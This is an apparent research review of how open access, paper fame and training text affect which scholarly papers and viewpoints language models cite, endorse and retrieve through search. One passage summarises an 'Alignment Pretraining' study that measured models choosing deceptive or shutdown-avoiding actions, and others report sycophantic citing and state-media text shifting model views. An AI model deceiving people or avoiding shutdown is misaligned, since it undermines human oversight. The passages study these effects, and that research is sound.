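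An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. For GPT-5 mini and a baseline of 52.5%, the middle of Naser's range, the ratio is (0.918 / 0.082) / (0.525 / 0.475), or about 10. The table compares this with the ratios for two hypothetical baselines, which represent possible open-access shares among papers that match the cited ones in field, age and number of citations.

| Model | Baseline 52.5% | Baseline 70% | Baseline 80% |
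|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (91.8% open) | 10.1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (85.8% open) | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (77.3% open) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

If the matched baseline were 80%, GPT-5 mini's apparent preference for open papers would shrink from tenfold to less than threefold, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would cite open papers slightly less often than the baseline predicts. The audit doesn't establish that 80% is the right figure. But without a matched baseline, a high share of open papers among a model's citations could reflect a strong preference for them, a weak one or none.

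The odds ratio also determines how much a preference for open papers could skew the views that a model cites. In the minimum-wage example, view A has 180 open and 420 paywalled papers, and view B has 240 open and 160 paywalled. If a model is w times as likely to cite an open paper as a paywalled one, view B's share of its citations is

(240w + 160) / (420w + 580)

With no preference (w = 1), B has 40% of the citations, the same as its share of the literature. B's share rises to 47% when w is 2.8 and to 54% when w is 10. The error in the baseline could therefore affect whether the minority view appears to be the majority one. If both sides publish openly at the same rate, B's share stays at 40% for any value of w.

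### How to settle the question

A matched comparison would remove most of the doubt about the baseline. For each real reference that a model names from memory, a researcher would pick several papers that the model did not name, matched on topic, year, type and approximate number of citations. The researcher would then compare the share of open-access papers in the two groups. Reliably distinguishing 85% from 80% would take about 900 references in each group, and more if the models keep naming the same papers. Naser has released the data, so anyone could try this after separating the references recalled from memory from those chosen from lists.

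Matching papers on citations would hide part of the effect of open access if open access brings a paper extra citations and those citations help models recall it. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with Wikipedia and distinguished the direct effect of open access from the total effect, which includes the part that works through citations. A study of models would need both estimates too.

Even a well-matched comparison could not rule out that authors make their more memorable papers open access. Davis's randomly chosen articles are not an ideal sample for testing models, because the physiology journals made the comparison articles free within a year, long before anyone trained a large language model on them. The university agreements that Wu and colleagues studied are more promising. A researcher could take articles from the same hybrid journals and test whether models better recall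 those by authors whose university had an agreement than those by authors whose university did not.

### The preference for famous papers

Fame has a much clearer effect on which papers models cite. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, sampled 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in leading journals across all fields. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, journal, year and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper actually had. Each paper's human and model lists therefore cover the same subject and are the same length. However, only about 43% of the model's 274,951 suggestions matched a real work.

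About 90% of the real references GPT-4o produced were among the 10% most cited works of their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate in the papers' own reference lists. The gap remained when GPT-4o's real references were compared with an equal number of the most cited works from each paper's own list, so it was not simply the result of GPT-4o producing fewer real references and being left with only the obvious ones.

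If 90% of cited works are in the top tenth, the odds of a cited work being there are about 81 times those for a work chosen at random. The largest odds ratio for open access in the table above, using the baseline least favourable to paywalled papers, is 10. Neither ratio is adjusted for the preferences of human authors, who also cite famous work, but fame appears to have a far stronger influence than open access.

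A preference for well-cited papers can also produce a high share of open-access references by itself. GPT-4o's real references came from research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) more often than those on the human lists did. Such research is well cited, and the NIH requires the resulting papers to be deposited in a public archive, so a model could name many open papers for these reasons.

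The journals GPT-4o cited most do not suggest a preference for open access. *PLOS ONE*, a large and fully open journal, was among the ten journals that human authors cited most but not among GPT-4o's ten. GPT-4o's list instead included the more prestigious subscription journals *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation*. Open access may still have helped GPT-4o recall particular papers in those journals, since many of those papers have free copies elsewhere.

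Algaba and colleagues' results also count against Naser's explanation for the differences between fields. GPT-4o's references were real more often for papers in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, even though the humanities publish less of their work openly. The researchers attribute this partly to scholars in those fields citing older work, since GPT-4o was much worse at naming recent publications.

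Only 8.8% of the model's real suggestions appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, so the model was not simply reproducing lists it had memorised. Its real suggestions were about as close to the paper's subject as the paper's actual references. But 28.7% of the real suggestions turned up for more than one paper. Researchers who rely on such suggestions would tend to read and cite the same works, and their papers would add more mentions of those works to the next training corpus.

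This could skew which viewpoints models cite. If one school of thought has a few celebrated papers and its critics have many moderately cited ones, a model will tend to cite the school and leave out the critics. Making every paper free might help the critics a little, since a paper's own text matters most when few others mention it, but it would not remove the imbalance.

### Which authors models remember

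Models favour well-known authors as well as well-known papers. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight regions. The researchers came equally from the most cited and least cited quarters of their groups. The score was roughly the share of a researcher's known coauthors whom the model named.

Measured against OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1's recall was 0.70 for the highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout 0.49 and 0.32. These scores are too high because the study compared only surnames and accepted loose matches, so "Martin" would match "Marino". When Kalhor and Mashhadi required a near-exact match, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, and the relative gap between the two groups widened.

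They suggest that open access contributes to the gap because well-cited researchers can more easily pay publication fees, but they did not measure this. Models don't need full text for this kind of recall. A paper's authors are listed together in the references of every article that cites it, so a model can learn who worked with whom from open articles that cite paywalled ones.

The study found some apparent exceptions to the pattern. DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap between highly cited and less cited researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa, and Mixtral showed none in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi take this to mean that the models' training data represent less cited African researchers relatively well. That would fit the high open-access rates in the poorest countries.

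The evidence for these exceptions is weak. They appear only when the reference is Google Scholar, which lists about 15 coauthors per researcher. With OpenAlex, which lists about 172, both models had significant gaps in every region. Each regional comparison involved only about 100 researchers at each citation level, too few to treat a non-significant difference as proof of equality. Highly cited and less cited researchers could also have similar scores because a model's output is inaccurate for both groups, which would be a different kind of imbalance.

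### Fewer critical citations

Counting the papers a model cites doesn't show whether it cites them as support, as rivals, or just as background. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared how people and models use citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 NLP conferences. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and asked six models to write a replacement and choose the same number of papers to cite. The models could see the sentences before and after, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers appeared online after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

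Another model then labelled each human and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Of the human citations, 21% were supporting and 19% contrasting. All six models wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations (10.7 to 17.2%), and five wrote a larger share of supporting ones (41% for GPT-5.1). The models replaced 12.5 to 31.1% of the contrasting human sentences with supporting ones, but made the opposite change in only 3.6 to 7.6% of cases.

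The labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But a second labelling model classified even fewer citations in the models' text as contrasting, and human annotators saw the same pattern, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain.

The models also chose different papers to disagree with. When human authors contrasted their work with someone else's, they tended to cite newer and less famous papers than they did for other purposes. For the same purpose, the models cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors' choices. The models favoured celebrated papers most strongly in supporting citations. Models are therefore most likely to leave out a recent, little-known paper that objects to a popular method.

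Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, while the models cited those same people in at most 1.6%. This could make schools of thought less likely to cite mainly their own members, although the models often just chose the best-known papers instead.

Paywalls are unlikely to explain any of these differences, because NLP conference papers are free online, as is most of the work they cite. Web search made little difference to how rarely GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to be agreeable, which many researchers attribute to post-training.

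In NLP, a contrasting citation often means only that a new method scored higher than an old one. The researchers did not test fields in which scholars dispute theories or policies. If models behave the same way in those fields, a chatbot reviewing minimum-wage research could cite both sides in the right proportions and still make economists appear to agree more than they do.

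## Whether models adopt the positions their training text favours

A model can learn a position without endorsing it, and it can describe a dispute fairly while taking a side. If asked about minimum wages, it might explain the argument that they destroy jobs, correctly estimate how many economists accept it, and still answer that the opposing argument is stronger. Questions about particular findings test what the model has learned. Comparing its account of a dispute with a survey of scholars tests whether the account is fair. Asking for the model's own judgement tests endorsement, but the answer is hard to interpret because developers train models in how to handle such questions and small changes in wording can alter the response.

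### Training on one side's documents

The most direct way to test whether text shapes a model's positions is to change the text. In 2023 Feng and colleagues compared models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text. They showed that political biases in a pretraining corpus carry over into a model's predictions on later tasks, according to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) groups this work with other studies that slightly changed a model's political leaning.

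More recent experiments have produced larger changes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had little Chinese text in its training data. They continued pretraining separate copies on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same dates, or random Chinese web pages. Each copy then went through the same English-language post-training and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese.

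After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy, while the version trained on web pages still called it an autocratic state.

State media is a close analogue to open-access publishing, because state-owned outlets often have no paywall and many independent newspapers do. Waight and colleagues suggest that this makes state media more likely to end up in training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public corpus, they matched 1.64% of documents to text that the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so most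 of this text had spread by copying, much as open articles repeat findings from paywalled ones. But the researchers did not vary paywalls in any of their six studies, and the state repeats its messages so often that they would be common in the corpus even if every newspaper were free.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) predicts that an institution will influence models most when it produces a great deal of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online. It reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A school of economists that writes in English produces a much smaller share of the text in its language, and its members don't repeat set phrases, so differences in open access between schools should affect models much less than state media do.

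Training a finished model on extra documents may also exaggerate their effect, since it learns from them last. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided this problem by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, though they studied how AI systems behave rather than a scholarly dispute. They added invented documents, about 1% of the corpus's tokens, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

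A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Training on documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and training on documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The researchers also tested a second set of questions for which they had written no documents. The documents about good behaviour still lowered the rate on these questions from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference on the second set.

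After identical post-training, the model that had seen good examples still behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. In one comparison, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had seen bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, although it had been worse before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

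The experiment used a very large amount of extra text. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents in each direction for every question in the first set, and each model saw extra documents from only one side. In the minimum-wage example, leaving out the paywalled papers still leaves 180 papers for view A and 240 for view B. The experiment shows that pretraining text can change what a model endorses, but a model might not respond measurably to a shift as small as the one in the minimum-wage example.

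### Political leanings in open corpora

Ceron and colleagues measured the political leanings of public training corpora and compared them with the answers of models trained on those corpora. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding code and mathematics subsets, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also recorded the stances documents took on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration.

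To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across the eight issues, between a dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it.

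| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

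The skew in the text is probably real. When checked against human labels, the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. A separate count based only on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning text in the three pretraining and midtraining datasets where such a count was possible.

The correlations are weaker evidence that the text produced the models' views. Each is calculated from only eight points, and the one for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, is not statistically significant. The stances in the pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would match Olmo's corpus nearly as well as Falcon's own. Ceron and colleagues call the relationship associative and don't claim that changing the data would change the stances in proportion.

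Left and right are also poor labels for scholarly positions. A paper that estimates job losses from a minimum wage might count as neutral because it recommends no policy, even though it supports one side of a dispute among economists.

### Economists' findings and opinions

Lee and colleagues tested positions closer to those in journals. They used EconCausal, which contains 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from leading journals. Four language models identified 1,056 findings for which people who favour government intervention and people who favour free markets would expect different results. In the researchers' example, a market-oriented economist would expect minimum wages to reduce hiring, while an interventionist might expect employment not to fall. Two economics professors accepted more than 93% of the classifications they checked.

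Twenty models then predicted the direction of each effect. In 878 cases, the published result supported either the interventionist or the market expectation. The models were right 70.3% of the time when it supported the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it supported the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist cases. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points when the researchers matched the two groups of cases on difficulty. The gap was largest in health care (20.2 points) and almost absent in trade (1.0).

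This looks like ideological bias, but the models may simply have learned the balance of the literature. The published results favoured intervention in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and when models predicted one of the two expected results, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest in the same proportions as the literature. With two possible answers,

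accuracy on interventionist results = k + (1 − k) × 0.577

accuracy on market results = k + (1 − k) × 0.423

If k is 0.3, these come to 70.4% and 59.6%, almost exactly the measured figures. The fit is partly luck, because the test also allowed "no effect" and "mixed" as answers, which would make the predicted gap smaller. The formula also does not account for two Claude models being slightly more accurate on market results. Still, much of the gap could come from guessing in line with published findings. A model that guesses this way would also be misled by a corpus that overrepresented one side's findings. Differences in access are unlikely to have caused this gap, since most economics articles first appear as free working papers.

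In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared the answers of 15 models with those of leading economists on 885 propositions that the Clark Center put to its panels between 2011 and 2026. They told the models to answer as "an expert academic economist". Individual economists chose their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time. The models chose it between 45.2% and 64.6% of the time, and 13 of the 15 chose it more often than the economists did. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

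If models tend to adopt the majority position, a skewed corpus could either switch a model's position or leave it unchanged. In the minimum-wage example, view B has 40% of the literature and 57% of the open papers. A model that endorsed each view in proportion to its share of the training text would endorse B 17 percentage points more often, but one that always adopted the majority view would switch from A to B. A gap in access between two evenly matched camps could then matter more than a larger gap in a dispute where one camp has 90% of the papers.

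Some evidence suggests that the models relied on text about particular propositions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for propositions published just after its training data ended. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no such jump, so this may not hold for models in general. All the models also did worse on propositions that divided the panel. This is partly a result of the measure, because the most common answer is a less meaningful target when only a few more experts chose it than the second most common.

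Gürdal and Torul also examined whether models favour a school of thought. American economists sometimes distinguish "freshwater" departments such as Chicago, which trust markets more, from "saltwater" ones such as Harvard and MIT, which are more willing to support government intervention. Ten of the 15 models matched freshwater economists more often than saltwater ones, but the differences were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than economists outside both groups, and saltwater economists 1.9 points more often.

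The reasons that models gave for their answers leaned the other way. On 346 contested propositions, the reasoning of 14 models was closer to that of the interventionist economist Daron Acemoglu than to that of the market-oriented John Cochrane. But Claude had written the arguments for both economists, so the result may reflect Claude's portrayal of them more than their actual views. Together, the two results give little reason to believe that models clearly favour either school.

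Both schools are part of the mainstream, so the comparison cannot show whether models underrepresent the views of Post-Keynesians or other heterodox economists. Testing that would require a panel of heterodox economists to respond to the same propositions.

The evidence that models favour American over European scholarship has a similar weakness. All 15 models matched the American panel more often than the European one, by up to 3.2 points among the five models Gürdal and Torul tested formally. They attribute the gap to the amount of English-language and American commentary in training data. However, only one proposition went to both panels, so the European questions may have been harder to match.

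In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to evaluate economic policy. The models gave more weight to growth, unemployment and inequality than to inflation and public debt. These priorities are value judgements as well as scholarly positions, and a model could have learned them from newspapers or post-training as easily as from journals.

### Philosophers' positions

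Philosophy is in some ways a better test than economics, because newspapers seldom discuss whether time has a privileged present or what makes a word vague. If a model takes a side on such questions, it is more likely to have learned its position from academic writing, or at least from encyclopedias and specialist blogs. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey also recorded the views of 1,785 philosophers.

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, put several models through that survey. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models' answers often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. Their answers also favoured vegetarianism or veganism more than philosophers' answers did, as well as views common among "Bayesian rationalists", who emphasise reasoning with probabilities, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with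 limited resources. Both groups publish heavily on free blogs and forums, which might explain the difference, but most of that writing is not scholarship. Freeborn suggests that training data and system prompts may both contribute.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well models describe philosophers' views, not which views the models endorse. They gave models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including where they had studied and what they specialised in, and asked how each person would answer the survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real philosophers' answers had an average variance of 0.062 per question. The models' answers had variances between 0.026 and 0.043, which made philosophers seem to agree much more than they do. For instance, the models tended to give specialists in a subject the same views about it.

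The method may explain part of this. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their single most likely answer. A model that correctly estimated that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept free will would therefore predict acceptance for all of them, and the predicted variance would be zero. The philosophers also answered only 19% of the questions, mostly in their own areas, while the models answered between 36% and 70%. Asking a model directly what share of philosophers hold each view would be a fairer test of whether it can describe the dispute.

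The researchers also post-trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on philosophers' survey answers. The model got better at reproducing the links between positions, but the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, so training on accurate examples of disagreement didn't teach it how much philosophers disagree.

Neither comparison is a good test of whether models favour Western theory. About half of the respondents to the 2020 survey were North American, so a model could match the survey answers closely and still answer questions about Indian or African philosophy poorly.

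### Other reasons for a match

When a model's positions resemble those in a body of text, the text may not be the cause. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) examined the liberal orientation of seven models and describe its causes as unclear, and there are several competing explanations.

Post-training is the strongest rival explanation for the positions models take. In the example answers used in Olmo 3's post-training, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is more than three times as high as in its pretraining text. But the model already leaned in the same direction before post-training, which mostly made its stances stronger. The developer's choices can also change a model's positions between versions. xAI's Grok 4 matched the economists' most common answer 59.0% of the time and Grok 4.1 only 45.2%, a drop that Gürdal and Torul attribute to changes in post-training.

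Models from different companies also disagree in ways that are hard to attribute to the corpus, since companies that all train on large web crawls probably share much of their text. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test with 100 ethical dilemmas in which Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models agreed on only about half of 119 positions about matters such as human nature and morality. However, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, its languages and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate the effects of the three.

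Post-training may also hide positions that a model has absorbed. The economists on the Clark Center's panels chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the models. Gürdal and Torul plausibly attribute this caution to post-training, but they could not confirm it because they tested no models from before post-training.

A model's positions may also come from journalism and forum posts, which probably outweigh papers on politically contested questions. If newspaper columns and open-access papers happen to favour the same positions, a researcher who looked only at the papers would overestimate their influence.

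Models may also agree with experts because the experts are right. When most economists reject a claim for good reasons, those reasons appear in textbooks, reviews and data as well as in papers. A model that weighed them well would reach the same conclusion whether its corpus was balanced or skewed. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that training larger models to be truthful also moves them politically left. A model's agreement with the majority is therefore most useful for judging the influence of its training text when the evidence is evenly divided.

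Finally, the way a question is asked can affect the answer. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test from 2025, asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them", which invites a performance more than a considered judgement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a way to measure such effects by varying the political vocabulary, premises or facts about the user in a question and comparing the answers. For example, a question about "illegal immigrants" might get a different answer from one about "undocumented migrants". Scholars' terms could have a similar effect, since an economist who calls a minimum wage a "price floor" hints at a view of it.

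Some of the results above are more robust to wording than others. Lee and colleagues repeated their test with five versions of the prompt on 16 models, and the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt. The language of the question can also affect the answer. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time.

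### An experiment that would isolate access

None of these studies varied which scholarly papers a model could learn from while keeping the rest of the corpus fixed. A suitable experiment would train matched models with and without the paywalled papers from a field in which scholars disagree.

Economics would be a reasonable field to study. Researchers could pick 100 disputes with about 500 papers each and have readers classify every paper by the position it takes, without knowing whether it is open access. At 9,000 tokens a paper, the 50,000 papers would come to 450 million tokens. That is 0.9% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, close to the share of added documents in Tice and colleagues' models.

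The team would first remove all 50,000 papers, including free manuscripts, from the general corpus. It would keep the news stories, textbooks and other papers that discuss them, because real models learn from those too. After pretraining one model on this corpus, the team would make five copies and give each a different midtraining stage, adding unrelated text where needed to keep the stages equal in length.

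| Copy | Papers added on each dispute | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Measures what the rest of the corpus teaches |
| Open | All the open papers | Represents a developer who collects only free text |
| Full | All the open and paywalled papers | Represents a developer who also has the paywalled text |
| Random | As many papers as in Open, drawn at random from the full set | Separates the balance of views from the amount of text |
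| One-sided | As many as in Open, all from one side | Checks that the test can detect an effect |

Comparing Open with Full would show the practical effect of paywalls. But Full also contains more papers, so any difference could come from the amount of text. Open and Random contain the same number of papers and differ mainly in the balance of views, along with anything else that distinguishes open papers from paywalled ones. For each dispute, researchers would ask both models what share of economists' papers support side B, and fit

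(Open's answer − Random's answer) = a + b × (B's share of open papers − B's share of all papers)

In the minimum-wage example, the last bracket is 17 percentage points. If b is 1, the model's account of a dispute shifts by as much as the balance of papers in its training text does. If b is 0, the balance of papers has no effect, perhaps because news and textbooks outweigh them. Disputes in which both sides publish openly at the same rate would have a bracket of zero and serve as a check. The same equation would work for endorsement if the model's answers were measured as the share of differently worded questions on which its answer favours B. Questions that ask the model to recall each side's findings would test knowledge.

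The researchers would question each model before and after identical post-training, to distinguish positions the model never absorbed from those that post-training suppressed. They would also repeat each midtraining run with the text in a different order, because models trained on the same text can give somewhat different answers.

The experiment would need a moderate amount of computing time by the standards of the field. One of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a chip widely used for training. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, a shared pretraining run and three repeats of each of the five midtraining stages would take about 45,000 GPU-hours. A European university could get the paywalled text most easily, because of the EU's text-mining rules for research.

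Adding the papers late in training may give them more influence than they would otherwise have. If the results showed a clear effect, the next step would be to train the Open and Random models from scratch, with the papers spread through the whole corpus. Repeating the experiment in a second field, such as philosophy, would also help. Newspapers rarely cover philosophers' disputes, so a larger b in philosophy than in economics would suggest that journalism usually outweighs the papers.

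## What models with search can read when they answer

A model trained on a lopsided set of papers can still give a balanced answer if it first searches for papers missing from its training data. Many assistants now search before they answer, and research tools such as Elicit and Consensus are built around search. But search can repeat the imbalance, because a paywall can interfere with both finding a paper and opening it.

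### From question to quotation

Asta, a research assistant that the Allen Institute released in August 2025, is unusually well documented. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes how Asta summarises the literature on a question.

1. Asta rewrites the question as two queries for Semantic Scholar, the institute's index of papers.
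2. One query searches about 108 million abstracts by keyword. The other searches by meaning through passages of about 500 words, taken from more than 12 million open papers.
3. Software ranks up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts and keeps the 50 items that best fit the question.
4. A language model extracts quotations from these, groups them by theme and writes a report with citations.

The limits in step 3 favour open papers. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions about research evaluation to Asta twice, it retrieved about 249 passages per question but only 11 abstracts. Asta may still cite a paywalled paper's abstract if a passage it quotes mentions that paper.

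Gaps in one index can affect several search tools. According to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search*, Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use Semantic Scholar, which lists more than 200 million publications. Elicit and Consensus also use OpenAlex, which has removed many abstracts of closed articles. If an index has neither a paper's abstract nor its text, a search can match little more than the title.

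### What the tools can open

Elicit searches the titles, abstracts and other metadata of more than 138 million open and paywalled papers, and the company says this search does not favour open access. For full text, Elicit relies on open copies, users' uploads and its agreements with publishers. In an undated message to users, the company reported using the full text of 40% of the papers in an average report, up from 30%. For the rest, it uses only the abstract.

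Consensus similarly starts with the abstracts of most papers but the full text of only the open ones, according to SMU Libraries in Singapore. Agreements give it access to more. De Gruyter Brill, which publishes heavily in the humanities, lets Consensus index and analyse the full text of its journals, but not use it for training. At the Texas Medical Center Library, Consensus also searches the library's subscription content.

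Some systems depend entirely on open text, as Wingfield and Wingfield feared. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) warns that its agent may miss about half of the relevant literature in some fields. It cites Lau and Golder (2025), who found that AI literature tools located 39.5% of relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches. Access can't fully explain that gap, since traditional searches also combine several databases and long lists of search terms.

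With general assistants, access can depend on the user's subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *Literature access*, the Claude Science app looks for open copies of a paper first, then tries links registered with Crossref. Next it tries publishers for which the user has a key, though a key doesn't replace a subscription. It then tries the user's library proxy, which gives software the same access as someone on campus, and finally the publisher's page.

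Publishers have also begun to sell AI access separately. Wiley's Scholar Gateway supplies Claude with excerpts from more than 3 million articles, mainly in science and medicine. Libraries that already subscribe to Wiley's journals have to upgrade after a trial period, according to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*. Elsevier's own assistant, LeapSpace, draws on Elsevier journals and on full text licensed from other publishers. Elsevier describes the ranking as neutral between publishers in *Inquire about LeapSpace today, the research-grade AI workspace*. However, it offers to index partners' articles from the past 25 years at most, so older schools of thought could be poorly represented.

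Two people who ask the same model the same question can get answers based on different papers, depending on what their universities pay for.

### One search with and without a library login

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured how much a university login affects AI agents' literature searches. A published review had found 102 articles that use the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Two coding agents, which work through a browser on the user's computer, each searched for these articles twice, once without a login and once with the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

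| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 published by Wiley | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Paywalls account for only part of the difference. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles in the set. Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. Logging in got the agents past some of these blocks as well as paywalls, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Scanning also made some articles hard to find. Wiley provides *Weather* articles from before about 2005 only as images, so a search cannot match words inside them.

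Full text was also unusually important for this task, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full text. A login should matter less for a question that abstracts answer well. The test covered one topic, and each agent ran once under each condition.

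The tools did not give a balanced account with full access either. The researchers gave three tools all 102 articles as PDFs and asked where the literature agreed. All three overstated the agreement, and one reported "absolute consensus", although the researchers had told them in the prompt not to claim consensus without evidence. Meteorologists use the term inconsistently. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism applied the term to warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles describe the plume itself as moist. One tool repeated the later description as fact.

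### Which sources the tools cite

Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in a Gemini report on measuring stress among police officers. Of the 49 that were peer-reviewed articles, 39 (80%) were open access, and Gemini could read only the abstracts of the other 10. The open-access share is within the range Naser found for references models produced without searching. Almost none of the articles came from major criminology journals, though Wheeler was unfamiliar with the subject and allows that those journals may not cover it.

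Jacques and colleagues tested three such tools on criminology and found that the more reliable ones drew mostly on open articles and free reports. Neither study compares the share of cited papers that are open with the share among similar papers the tools did not cite, so both have the same baseline problem as Naser's audit.

Posting work online for free can change which sources a model with search uses. When Wheeler asked ChatGPT about gunshot detection, it used three pages from the personal website of Eric Piza, a criminologist, and two from the National Institute of Justice, the US government's criminal justice research agency.

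The data for Asta are far more extensive, covering about 2.1 million publications it had cited by October 2025. arXiv supplied the most (53,903), followed by the open journals *PLOS ONE* (32,345) and *Scientific Reports* (20,392). All three are very large, so the ranking alone does not establish a preference for open work. More than half of the cited publications dated from 2020 or later, when open access was more common.

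Asta's references are also unstable. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated their ten questions after four days, between 34% and 95% of the original references reappeared. The lowest figure was for a question about whether open access increases citations. Auditors who ask each question only once could easily mistake this variation for bias.

AI search tools may find research from more countries than conventional databases do. Chandler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *'GenAI' Literature Search Tools and Scholarly Diversity*, collected the top 20 articles on four topics in higher education from five AI tools and five conventional databases. The AI tools' results came from a much wider range of countries, but were not consistently better balanced by gender. Both kinds of search favoured highly cited articles in high-impact journals.

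The choice of index may explain the difference. *Beyond openness* cites evidence that OpenAlex covers African research and open journals from poorer countries better than Web of Science and Scopus do. This is evidence against the Wingfields' fear that AI search will marginalise scholars in the Global South, at least for those whose work is in the index, but it is weaker evidence about viewpoints.

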